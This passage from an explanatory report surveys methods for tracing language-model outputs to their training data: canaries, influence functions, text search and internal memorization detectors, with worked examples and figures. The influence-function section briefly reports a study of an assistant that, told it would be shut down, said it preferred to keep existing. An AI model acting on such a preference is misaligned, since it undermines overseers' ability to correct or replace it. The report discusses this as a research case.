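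The test could still help in a copyright dispute. If a chatbot derives from a model with known training data, evidence about that data also applies to the chatbot. But running the test requires access to the training order, which developers often keep secret.

### What a detected mark leaves open

An owner can't mark copies of a work that developers have already collected. George R. R. Martin's publisher could put a canary in the next electronic edition of *A Game of Thrones*, but failing to detect it in a model wouldn't show whether the model was trained on older copies.

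A detected mark is evidence that the model trained on the marked copy, or on something copied from it. It doesn't show that the model memorized the surrounding work. A news site might repeat one hidden string on 5,000 pages, each with a different article, and the model could learn the string without memorizing any of the articles. A detected mark also doesn't show where a particular output came from. Detecting a mark in Coates's book, for example, would not show that the model got the Obama quotation from the book.

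An output is more closely tied to the marked source when it contains the mark itself, as Feist's directory did. If a chatbot names a street that a mapmaker invented, the name must have come from the marked map or a copy, unless a model might make up the same name. But the chatbot could have retrieved the map from the web while answering, rather than learned the name in training, and the name doesn't show that anything else in the answer came from the map.

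## Influence functions and training-data attribution

A developer who has kept the training data can estimate which training texts affected an output, even if nobody planted a mark in them. This is called training-data attribution. The usual tool is the influence function, which estimates how an output's probability would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. It takes far less computation than retraining the model without the example. Its estimates can be used to rank every training text, but the top-ranked text is not necessarily the source.

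### Deriving the formula

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. The derivation has four steps:

1. Train the model until its average loss is as low as possible. Each example still pushes the parameters in the direction that would lower its own loss, but the pushes cancel out.
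2. Give one example, z, a little extra weight, ε. The pushes no longer cancel, so the parameters move until they do.
3. Calculate the movement, which is approximately −ε H⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Multiply the movement by ∇L(q), which gives the change in the loss on the output, q.

Dividing by ε gives the influence of the example on the output:

influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, a list of how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. ∇L(q) is the same list for the output. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move if the example had more weight in training. They move farther in directions where the loss curves gently, because moving that way raises the loss on the other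 examples only slightly.

A negative influence means that giving the example more weight makes the output more likely, though many researchers flip the sign so that a high score means this. Removing one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in the output's loss is the influence times −1/n.

A model with one parameter is small enough to work by hand. Let p be the probability that "pepper" follows "salt and", and let the training data contain eight examples with "pepper" and two with "vinegar". Training sets p to 0.8. The loss on a "pepper" example is −log p, so its gradient is −1/0.8 = −1.25. For "vinegar" the loss is −log(1 − p) and the gradient is 1/0.2 = 5. The Hessian is a single number, the average second derivative:

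H = 0.8 × (1/0.8²) + 0.2 × (1/0.2²) = 6.25

Extra weight on a "pepper" example therefore moves p at a rate of 1.25 / 6.25 = 0.2. Removing the example is a weight change of −1/10, so p should fall by 0.02. The loss on the output "pepper" should then rise by 1.25 × 0.02 = 0.025. Retraining on the other nine examples gives a rise of 0.028. The predictions for p are also close:

| Example removed | Predicted p | p after retraining |
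|---|---|---|
| One "pepper" | 0.780 | 0.778 |
| One "vinegar" | 0.880 | 0.889 |

A "vinegar" example moves p about four times as far as a "pepper" example because the model predicts "vinegar" badly. Koh and Liang point out that high-loss examples generally have more influence, so outliers can dominate a model. They also tested the formula on a simple handwritten-digit classifier. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on one test image, the predictions closely matched the results of retraining.

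### Scaling the formula to language models

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated influences in a model of that size using an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the signals coming in are independent of the gradients coming back, so two smaller tables can replace the full one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. A further correction rescales the approximation to fit the observed gradients better. Grosse's team applied the method to only some of the model's layers and could search only a fraction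 of the training data.

Other methods first compress the gradients by multiplying each one by a random matrix. This shortens it from billions of numbers to thousands while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes two such methods. TRAK, from 2023, estimates the Hessian from how the compressed gradients vary together. TrackStar, which the paper introduces, does the same but first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size. It then reduces the weight of features common to all questions of the same format and scales every gradient to the same length. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues could use TrackStar to search all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters, with compressed gradients that took up 87 terabytes.

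Giving every gradient the same length improves the ranking, but the score becomes a measure of similarity between −1 and 1 and no longer estimates how much the output's probability would change.

A method can also score much higher in a small test than in a full search. Chang's team measured how high each method ranked a sentence stating a given fact, using the mean reciprocal rank, which counts a correct sentence as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place, and so on. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 when the correct sentences were mixed with 300 others, and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million.

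### What the estimate means in a neural network

The derivation assumes that there is a single best setting of the parameters and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training early. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters by removing single training examples and retraining, with 20 removals for each of five image networks trained on handwritten digits. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, which is practically no relationship.

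Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five causes:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished model.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a term that keeps the parameters near their current values.
- The formula treats an unfinished training run as finished.
- It replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Computers solve the resulting equations only approximately.

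The first three caused most of the mismatch, so Bae's team defined a different target that includes them. This target is the result of starting from the finished model and reducing the weight of one example, while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to their original values. The influence estimates matched this target much better, with rank correlations from 0.52 to 0.99. The team concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people thought they were estimating.

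This defence is good for some uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, but weaker for deciding where an output came from. The estimate predicts what would happen if a finished model lost a little of what it had learned from a text, whereas counterfactual memorization concerns a model that never trained on the text. A model that has memorized a passage may barely change when the text's training weight is slightly altered, even if it could never have produced the passage without training on the text.

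### Scoring methods against retrained models

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways of evaluating attribution. One checks whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, as in the test with sentences stating facts. The other checks whether it can predict the behaviour of retrained models, and usually works like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples.
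2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its loss on the output.
3. Predict each of those losses by adding up the estimated effects of the omitted examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

*MAGIC* achieved almost perfect scores by avoiding the usual approximations. It works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the output. With 1% of the data removed, it scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods. It scored 0.97 on fine-tuning the language model Gemma 2B, where EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such calculation per output can be used to predict the effect of removing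 any subset of the data.

Each output requires its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The developer must also hold the randomness of training fixed and use a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in weight, which many standard procedures don't. One workaround is to leave the first few hundred training steps out of the analysis, but the analysis then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. An outsider could not do any of this for a commercial chatbot.

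The high scores also come from tests that remove data at random. Leaving out a random 1% of the data will hardly ever remove every copy of a famous passage, so a score of 0.97 doesn't show that a method could predict the effect of removing them all. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the removals approached 20% of the data. For more approximate methods, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies of language models found influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

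### What the top-ranked texts contain

Grosse's team looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant, told that it would be shut down, said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts all shared short runs of tokens with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One, about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution, contained the word "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is about to lose its human crew. The next described a man close to death in a desert.

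The larger model therefore seems to connect texts by theme and the smaller one by wording. The difference was smaller for simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation. For these, the most influential texts often contained the answer, whatever the model's size. These examples are somewhat selective, because the researchers normally excluded texts whose influence came from only a few tokens. They did so because such texts often looked irrelevant, but they could not tell whether the high scores were errors. The models they analysed were also smaller than the one that wrote the assistant's replies.

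Chang and colleagues tested whether the most influential texts state the facts a model produces. They gave their model 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", then searched its training data for the sources of the correct answers. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

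| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank of a text stating the fact | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Facts with such a text in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average change in the answer's probability after one more training step on a top-ten text | +0.83% | +2.11% |

Text search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. The last row favours TrackStar somewhat, because a single training step is close to what a gradient measures. The row also shows how the finished model responds to a text, rather than what the model learned from it during training.

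Some of the passages TrackStar retrieves make sense as influences even though they don't state the fact. For the native language of a man with a Dutch name, it retrieved a passage saying that he was born in Amsterdam. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, its top result was a listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the city where Cadillac was founded, its top result was the description of a podcast about comics and the film character Happy Gilmore, but that result is probably noise.

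In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained models to check which facts depended on particular sentences. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same data without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common. The first model learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the second did not learn 261 of these. For those 261 facts, only 19% of the top ten texts mentioned both parts, while 66% mentioned just one.

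A page about Paris that never mentions France could still help a model name France's capital, by making "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about capitals. So the low figure doesn't prove that the rankings were wrong. But someone who wants to credit the source of a fact usually wants the text that states it, and other texts often rank above it.

### Searching for matching text

A developer can also search the training data for an output's wording without estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of training tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026). It finds the longest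 exact matches with the output and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them.

A text-search match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model needed them. That limitation is easy to understand, whereas an influence score looks like a measurement of cause even when the approximation behind it is poor. A text search can also reveal other possible sources. For the Obama quotation in Ta-Nehisi Coates's book, a good search would return the speech and news reports as well as the book.

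Exact search misses altered text. In tests on code, OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces, and many unrelated files contain those pieces.

### How rankings produce false attributions

Some texts rank high for many different outputs because their gradients are large. Without a correction for this, Chang's search often returned long, irrelevant passages, and its mean reciprocal rank was only 0.003. In an extreme case, Grosse and colleagues looked for the source of a plan to make paperclips, and a highly ranked text for their smallest model was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

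Scaling all gradients to the same length largely removes this advantage but can favor very short texts. In Sindlinger's experiment, 22% of the top texts for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." One name accounts for much of the gradient in such a short text, and scaling increases its weight. A simple check is to run the search on unrelated outputs and discount any document that keeps appearing.

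Texts on the same topic cause a different kind of error. If a model writes a scene about a dying king, fantasy novels might rank high because they contain dying kings. Those novels may have made the scene more likely, even if the model copied no sentence from them.

#### A passage with 1,000 copies

Duplicates are the most serious problem for tracing a memorized passage. Suppose the one-parameter model's training data includes ten documents that contain the opening words of a famous line but continue differently. We can compare the effect of adding one document that contains the whole line with the effect of adding 1,000 such documents, where p is the probability of the famous continuation.

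| | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| p after training on everything | 0.091 | 0.990 |
| Predicted fall in p from removing one copy | 0.083 | 0.00001 |
| Predicted fall in p from removing every copy | 0.083 | 0.0098 |
| Actual fall in p from removing every copy | 0.091 | 0.990 |

With 1,000 copies, the formula gives each one almost no influence, which matches exact retraining when other copies remain. But adding up the predictions for all 1,000 gives a p of about 0.98 without any copies, when it would actually be zero. The average loss curves so sharply at p = 0.990 that removing one copy barely changes p. The formula applies that same small change to every further removal, although removing the last few copies would change p a great deal. A better approximation of the Hessian would not fix the problem, because the formula in this example already uses the exact Hessian.

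*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) studies the effect of reweighting a whole group of examples at once and compares its estimates with a response that is not assumed to be linear. This approach suits duplicates better, but someone still has to find all the copies first.

Real models show the same pattern. Grosse's team gave their largest model the first half of the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, "Happy families are all alike", and looked for the training texts that most raised the probability of the second half. The top-ranked text scored only 0.009, so one more copy of it would raise that probability by less than 1%. For a passage from the Gettysburg Address, the top score was 0.452, enough to raise the probability by about 57%. The top-ranked text for the *Anna Karenina* line was a review of another novel, *The Dinner*, that quotes it. The model could probably have learned the line from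 many other texts, in which case it would be wrong to call the review the source. A low top score is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't memorize a passage.

#### Random variation and the choice of method

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change how documents rank by influence. Suppose two documents raise an output's log-probability by 0.010 and 0.008 on average, but each effect varies independently between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.005. The weaker document would come first in about 39% of runs. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only one seed for each model, so their results don't show how stable the rankings are. MAGIC avoids this variation, but its ranking applies to only one training run.

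The choice of method can matter as much. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even if other methods give negative results. An expert could reduce this risk by recording the method and its settings before looking at any results.

#### Texts the model never trained on

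The formula needs only a text's gradient, so anyone with the model can calculate an influence score for a text that was never in its training data. Grosse's team did this with invented sentences about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia, both fictional. Sentences that named the office before the man scored high for a prompt about who held it. Sentences that put the name first scored much lower, and removing the rest of their information made almost no difference.

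An influence score estimates the effect of giving a text some weight in training, whether or not it had any before, so a high score is not evidence that the text was in the training data. The result on word order also suggests that a document could state the right fact and still rank low.

### The defence of influence functions

Influence functions pass several tests. When Grosse and colleagues tried six famous passages, the top-ranked texts always contained the exact words, so their method can find training text that a model has obviously memorized. In most of their experiments, Sindlinger's team found higher average scores for sentences that contained the relevant fact or grammatical pattern. Many of the other top-ranked texts were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself".

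Chang and colleagues add that the most influential texts were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained on more data, so better models may produce rankings that make more sense to people. But influence and factual support still differed considerably. Even in their largest model, training on a sentence that stated the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for the texts TrackStar retrieved from the same collection.

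These are good reasons to use influence functions for studying how models learn, where it is enough to be right on average. That is not enough for an accusation, which is about one document. The rankings are most reliable for famous passages, but a text search would also find those matching documents, usually with far less computation. Influence scores add more when the wording differs, but documents that merely share the topic are then also harder to rule out.

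### Why a first place needs a null distribution

The highest influence score in a ranking may be far above the average without being unusual for a top score. If the scores of 365 million passages were random and followed a bell curve, the highest would still be nearly six standard deviations above the average. Real scores can be more extreme. Grosse's team found that the highest scores for most outputs roughly followed a power law, under which very large values are much more common than under a bell curve.

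To judge it, an investigator needs a null distribution, the range of scores that would occur under an innocent explanation. The choice of null hypothesis depends on the claim:

- **The model memorized something to produce this output.** Run the same search on comparable passages published after training ended, and see how often their top scores are as high.
- **This document affected the output more than others of its kind would.** Calculate scores for similar texts that were not in the training data, and see where the disputed document ranks among them.

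The second comparison is possible because the formula also works for unseen texts. If a novel ranks first among the training texts for a disputed paragraph, but 30 of 99 comparable unseen novels would have scored at least as high, the p-value is (1 + 30) / (99 + 1), or 31%, by the same calculation as in the conformal test for extraction. The novel's top rank is therefore no evidence that the paragraph came from that novel in particular. The comparison can also miss a real source, because training on a text tends to shrink its gradient and may lower its score.

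Researchers more often compare top-ranked texts with random ones. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, removes the top-ranked parts of GPT-2's fine-tuning data, retrains the model, and uses the removal of random parts as a control. This can show that a ranking is better than chance, but outranking a random text is too weak a test to support an accusation. Almost any fantasy novel would influence a scene about a dying king more than a random web page would.

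Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. A developer can reduce that risk by treating the top-ranked training examples as candidates, adding every near-duplicate that a text search finds, and retraining a model without any of these examples. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to make this practical.

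## Signs of recall inside the model

Someone with access to a model's parameters can investigate whether it recalled a text or generated it independently, without first searching for a source. If recall and independent generation looked different inside the model, an investigator might be able to classify a one-sentence match, which is too short to judge by length alone. Researchers have found such differences, but mostly in averages over many texts.

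A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A token's hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

### Locating memorized paragraphs

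Early work looked for where a model stores a memorized paragraph. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs, which they counted as memorized. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which the model got at most ten tokens right before its first mistake.

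Gradients for memorized paragraphs were more concentrated in the lower layers than gradients for non-memorized ones. One attention head near the bottom of the model stood out, and it attended mainly to rare tokens, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". Rare tokens in the prompt also affected the output. In one case, replacing the single word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens.

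As a check, Stoehr and colleagues tried to make the model unlearn the memorized paragraphs by adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked better than adjusting all the weights and did less damage to other outputs. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not work.

The experiment identified weights that can disrupt recitation when changed, but the text may not be stored in them. Both groups in the comparison also came from the training data, and the memorized paragraphs were, almost by definition, far more probable under the model. An unseen paragraph that was equally easy to predict might have produced the same gradients.

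### Replacing hidden states during recitation

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) made a better comparison by training pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained certain passages. They tested which hidden states a recited token depended on by replacing one hidden state in the prompt with one from a random text. If the model then predicted a different token, the recited token had depended on the original state.

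A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog applies this to the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which ends "thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on the hidden states for the Dursleys' names. The word "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", and almost any language model would predict it there. The model gave the same continuation even when the prompt called the family Slytherin and had them living at number twenty-one.

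The team then examined 2,000 tokens from memorized passages. The control model, which had not trained on the passages, predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly. For the rest, the researchers copied hidden states from the trained model into the control model. This could make the control model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the layer used the control model's own attention or feed-forward weights. The trained model therefore produced memorized text largely with mechanisms it also used for ordinary text.

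These results also weaken the case for localization. Huang and colleagues retested unlearning methods, including the one that adjusts 0.1% of the weights, using prompts that started at a different point or replaced a word with a similar one. For two of the three methods, the share of passages that the model still recited in full rose from 22% to 56%.

If a model recites "thank" and then predicts "much" in the ordinary way, the sentence is partly recited and partly composed. The intervention experiments make a simple switch for recitation unlikely, but they don't rule out a weaker statistical sign spread over many components. They mostly used a model with 160 million parameters, although the researchers confirmed the pattern of dependence in one with 6.9 billion.

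More recently, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied how a model starts a recitation separately from how it continues one. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connected components that perform a given function, and found that circuits that start a recitation can also continue it, but some circuits can only continue it. A detector might therefore work at the first recited token but fail in the middle of the passage, or the reverse.

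### Separating recitation by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the curvature of the loss, which also appears in the formula for influence, to look for a sign that all memorized texts share. The loss on a single memorized text is sharply curved in some directions, because a small change in the weights can stop the model from reciting the text correctly. But these directions differ from text to text.

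Suppose each of 1,000 texts has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the other texts' directions. The average curvature in each of those directions, taken over all the texts, is 0.1. If every text also has a curvature of 1 in a shared direction, the average there is 1. Directions with low average curvature should therefore hold most of what is specific to single texts.

The method has four steps:

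1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model and record the signals entering each weight matrix and the gradients coming back.
2. Use these records to split the matrix into components, each linking one input direction to one output direction.
3. Estimate each component's curvature as λ × μ, where λ is the average squared gradient along its output direction and μ is the average squared signal along its input direction.
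4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo 2 7B. The model's success rate on a set of memorized 48-token continuations fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the method, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from examples of memorized text reduced the rate on quotations only to 60%. The result on quotations is good evidence that the low-curvature components are involved in recitation in general.

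But removing them also damaged other abilities:

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model produced the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

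A detector based on these components could therefore mistake a sum or an obscure fact for a recited passage. Merullo's team doesn't know why arithmetic gets worse. The model may have memorized the sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. If a model gives the 31-digit value of 2 to the power of 100, curvature can't be used to tell whether it remembered the number or worked it out.

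Later work found that the separation depends on which layer is examined and which pictures are used to calculate curvature. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, made small image classifiers memorize 500 pictures of random noise. When they kept only the 45 or so highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the classifier did nearly as well on real pictures but got fewer than 30% of the noise pictures right. The last layer showed no separation. In a second experiment, with wrongly labelled pictures, the separation was clearer when they calculated curvature from correctly labelled pictures only. An investigator who doesn't know which training items the model memorized can't make that selection.

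Bernstein and colleagues also stress that the method works on memorized material in bulk, not on chosen items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit with a different kind of curvature, which measures how the loss responds to changes in the picture. The average curvature over the training pictures rose as an image generator began to copy, but a picture's own curvature did not predict how often the generator copied it.

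### Detectors for image generators

In image generators, a simpler sign of recall is the strength of the prompt's effect. At each step, a typical generator predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the difference between the two predictions is the prompt's effect. An ordinary prompt gives different pictures from different starting noise, but a memorized prompt gives the same picture from almost any starting noise, so its effect must be unusually strong.

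Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, turned this into a score:

d = average over steps t of ‖ε(xₜ, prompt) − ε(xₜ, empty prompt)‖

Here xₜ is the noisy picture at step t, ε is the model's noise prediction, and the bars mean the size of the difference. A high score suggests memorization. The generator already makes both predictions, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

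The test on Stable Diffusion used 500 prompts known to reproduce training pictures and 2,000 others. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the score from the first step of generating a single picture detected 76% of the memorized prompts. With 32 pictures and ten steps, it detected 98.8%.

But these figures depend on the choice of test prompts. Wen and colleagues assumed that the 2,000 comparison prompts were not memorized. Some were random strings of characters, which are easy to tell from real captions. A harder test would use detailed captions of pictures that the model had trained on but not memorized. Tests of newer detectors have mostly reused the same positive examples. *Broken Memories* (2026) and *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) both use the 500 prompts known to be memorized, so good results from several detectors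 are not independent evidence that any of them would catch new cases.

### Tests on unseen data

Some 2026 studies test internal signs of recall on data that was not used to build the detector. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on hidden states to distinguish memorized texts, such as the opening of a standard software licence, from paraphrases in the same style. A probe trained on one such pair was always right, but only because it had learned the texts' wording. They therefore trained it on several pairs and tested it on a pair left out of training.

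As a control, they also measured how accurately a probe could tell apart two sets of paraphrases, neither of which was memorized, and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy on the first task. If the probe were right 95% of the time on the first task and 65% on the second, the gap would be 0.30. The average gaps were 0.35 for Pythia 70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral 7B.

Without the subtraction, the results would have looked much stronger, because the probe could tell the two sets of paraphrases apart about 80% of the time in the middle layers of Mistral 7B. Even the subtraction doesn't correct for everything. In a version of the experiment with seven texts, an untrained Pythia model with random weights had a gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model. The gap was largest in the first layer of the untrained model and in a middle layer of the trained one, so training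 did add something. But more than half of the average gap could arise without any memorization.

The sign was also only loosely connected to recitation. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe relied on from the hidden states of one layer, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model kept reciting. In a small test model, four unlearning methods stopped the recitation but left the probe's accuracy at 100%. Rupa and Andy reasonably take this as evidence that unlearning leaves traces. For someone asking where an output came from, it also means the probe could give a positive result when the model wasn't reciting.

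Probes for membership in the training data do worse. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) got an AUC of 0.78 when the members were older than the non-members. When members and non-members came from the same collections of chatbot training data, the best AUCs were 0.55 and 0.61. The probe in the first test beat a classifier that used only the text, but it may still have detected age rather than membership, since a model's hidden states can reflect how recent a topic is in ways that word counts miss.

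Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled error rate in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They monitored a small image generator at each of its 18 steps. Eighteen independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would raise at least one false alarm about 60% of the time. To avoid this, they compared each run's highest score with the highest scores from 383 runs that had produced new pictures, using the same reasoning as the conformal test for extraction. With a target of 5%, the false-positive rates for two scores were 4.4% and 5.0%, and both scores detected more than 99% of the copies.

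These figures apply only to clear cases. Jing and colleagues counted a picture as a copy if its similarity to the nearest training picture was above 0.9, and as new if the similarity was below 0.5. They left out the pictures in between, which are the ones people are most likely to disagree about.

### Recitation without a named source

Even a perfect detector that showed Llama was reciting the Obama quotation in Ta-Nehisi Coates's book couldn't tell us whether the model had learned the words from the book, the speech or a news site. Identifying the source document requires other methods, such as a text search or influence estimates, which have their own errors. For images, as the flooring advertisements showed, a strong response to a caption doesn't necessarily mean that the model memorized the picture paired with it.

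Idioms cause a similar difficulty. A model that completes a proverb is probably reciting it, so a positive result for recall would be correct. But thousands of texts contain the proverb, and none of them can usefully be called the source of the model's completion.

A detector also inherits the mistakes in its labels. Merullo's team counted a passage as memorized if the model correctly predicted every token of a training continuation. Some passages can meet that standard without being memorized. Pythia, for example, could complete the list of clinical abbreviations before training on it. A detector trained on such labels might learn to recognize predictable text and still score well in its own test, because the test labels would contain the same mistake.

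### Validating a detector

Pairs of models like those Huang, Yang and Potts trained would provide better labels. A developer could train one copy of a model on new passages, leave those passages out of the other copy's training, and run the detector on both with the same prompts. Topic, date and style would then be the same for both copies. If the detector also flagged the passages in the copy that never trained on them, it would be responding to the text rather than to memorization.

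The test should also include passages that the untrained copy completes with equal confidence. Otherwise the detector might only be measuring generation probability, which an investigator can calculate directly.

Researchers need to measure a detector's false-positive rate separately for idioms, common facts, sums and templates, since a low average could hide a high rate for one of them. Each measurement takes many examples. Even if a detector produced no false positives on 300 independent sums, we could be only about 95% confident that its false-positive rate on sums was below 1%. Rupa and Andy's largest set had 30 memorized texts.

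Finally, the investigator would have to choose the layer, score and threshold in advance and then check the error rate on the model in dispute, because a threshold that works for one model may not work for another. Anyone can do this with a downloadable model, but only the developer or an expert with access to the model's internals could do it for a commercial chatbot.

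## Matches of ideas, methods and proofs

A proof can depend on an earlier paper without sharing a sentence with it. If a model changes the notation, reorders the steps and explains them in new words, the longest run of matching text may be a stock phrase such as "without loss of generality". In that case, an extraction test will find nothing. The model may also have learned the argument without memorizing the paper's wording. Proof-checking software such as Lean can't detect the dependence either, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

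Retraining a model without the argument would still work in principle, but the argument may appear in different words in papers, lecture notes and forum posts, and a search for near-duplicates would miss most of these versions.

Independent matches are also common. A short problem may have only one natural solution, so two people who solve it separately will often write the same proof.

### Erdős problems that already had answers

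Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects more than a thousand problems from the papers of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. The Decoder explains that listing a problem as "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

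Weil deleted the post. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke accurately describe the result as locating published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. GPT-5 answered with references, so its sources were clear. When a model writes out a proof without citing a source, it is harder to judge whether the proof was memorized.

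A team led by Google DeepMind met that difficulty two months later. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The remaining 13 answered the intended question:

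| What the team concluded | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia solved the problem, and nobody has found an earlier solution | 2 |
| Aletheia solved one part, and nobody has found an earlier solution to that part | 2 |
| Aletheia wrote a solution, and people then found one in the literature | 4 |
| Aletheia identified a published solution | 5 |

So four answers appeared new and nine were already in the literature. For the four rediscovered solutions, the team read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not taken them directly from the publications. Reading logs can reveal what an agent looked up, but not what its model learned in training. Feng and colleagues therefore warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training data without credit. The term is similar to the doctrine under which George Harrison lost his case. A model's failure to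 mention a source is no better evidence of independent work than Harrison's sincere denial was.

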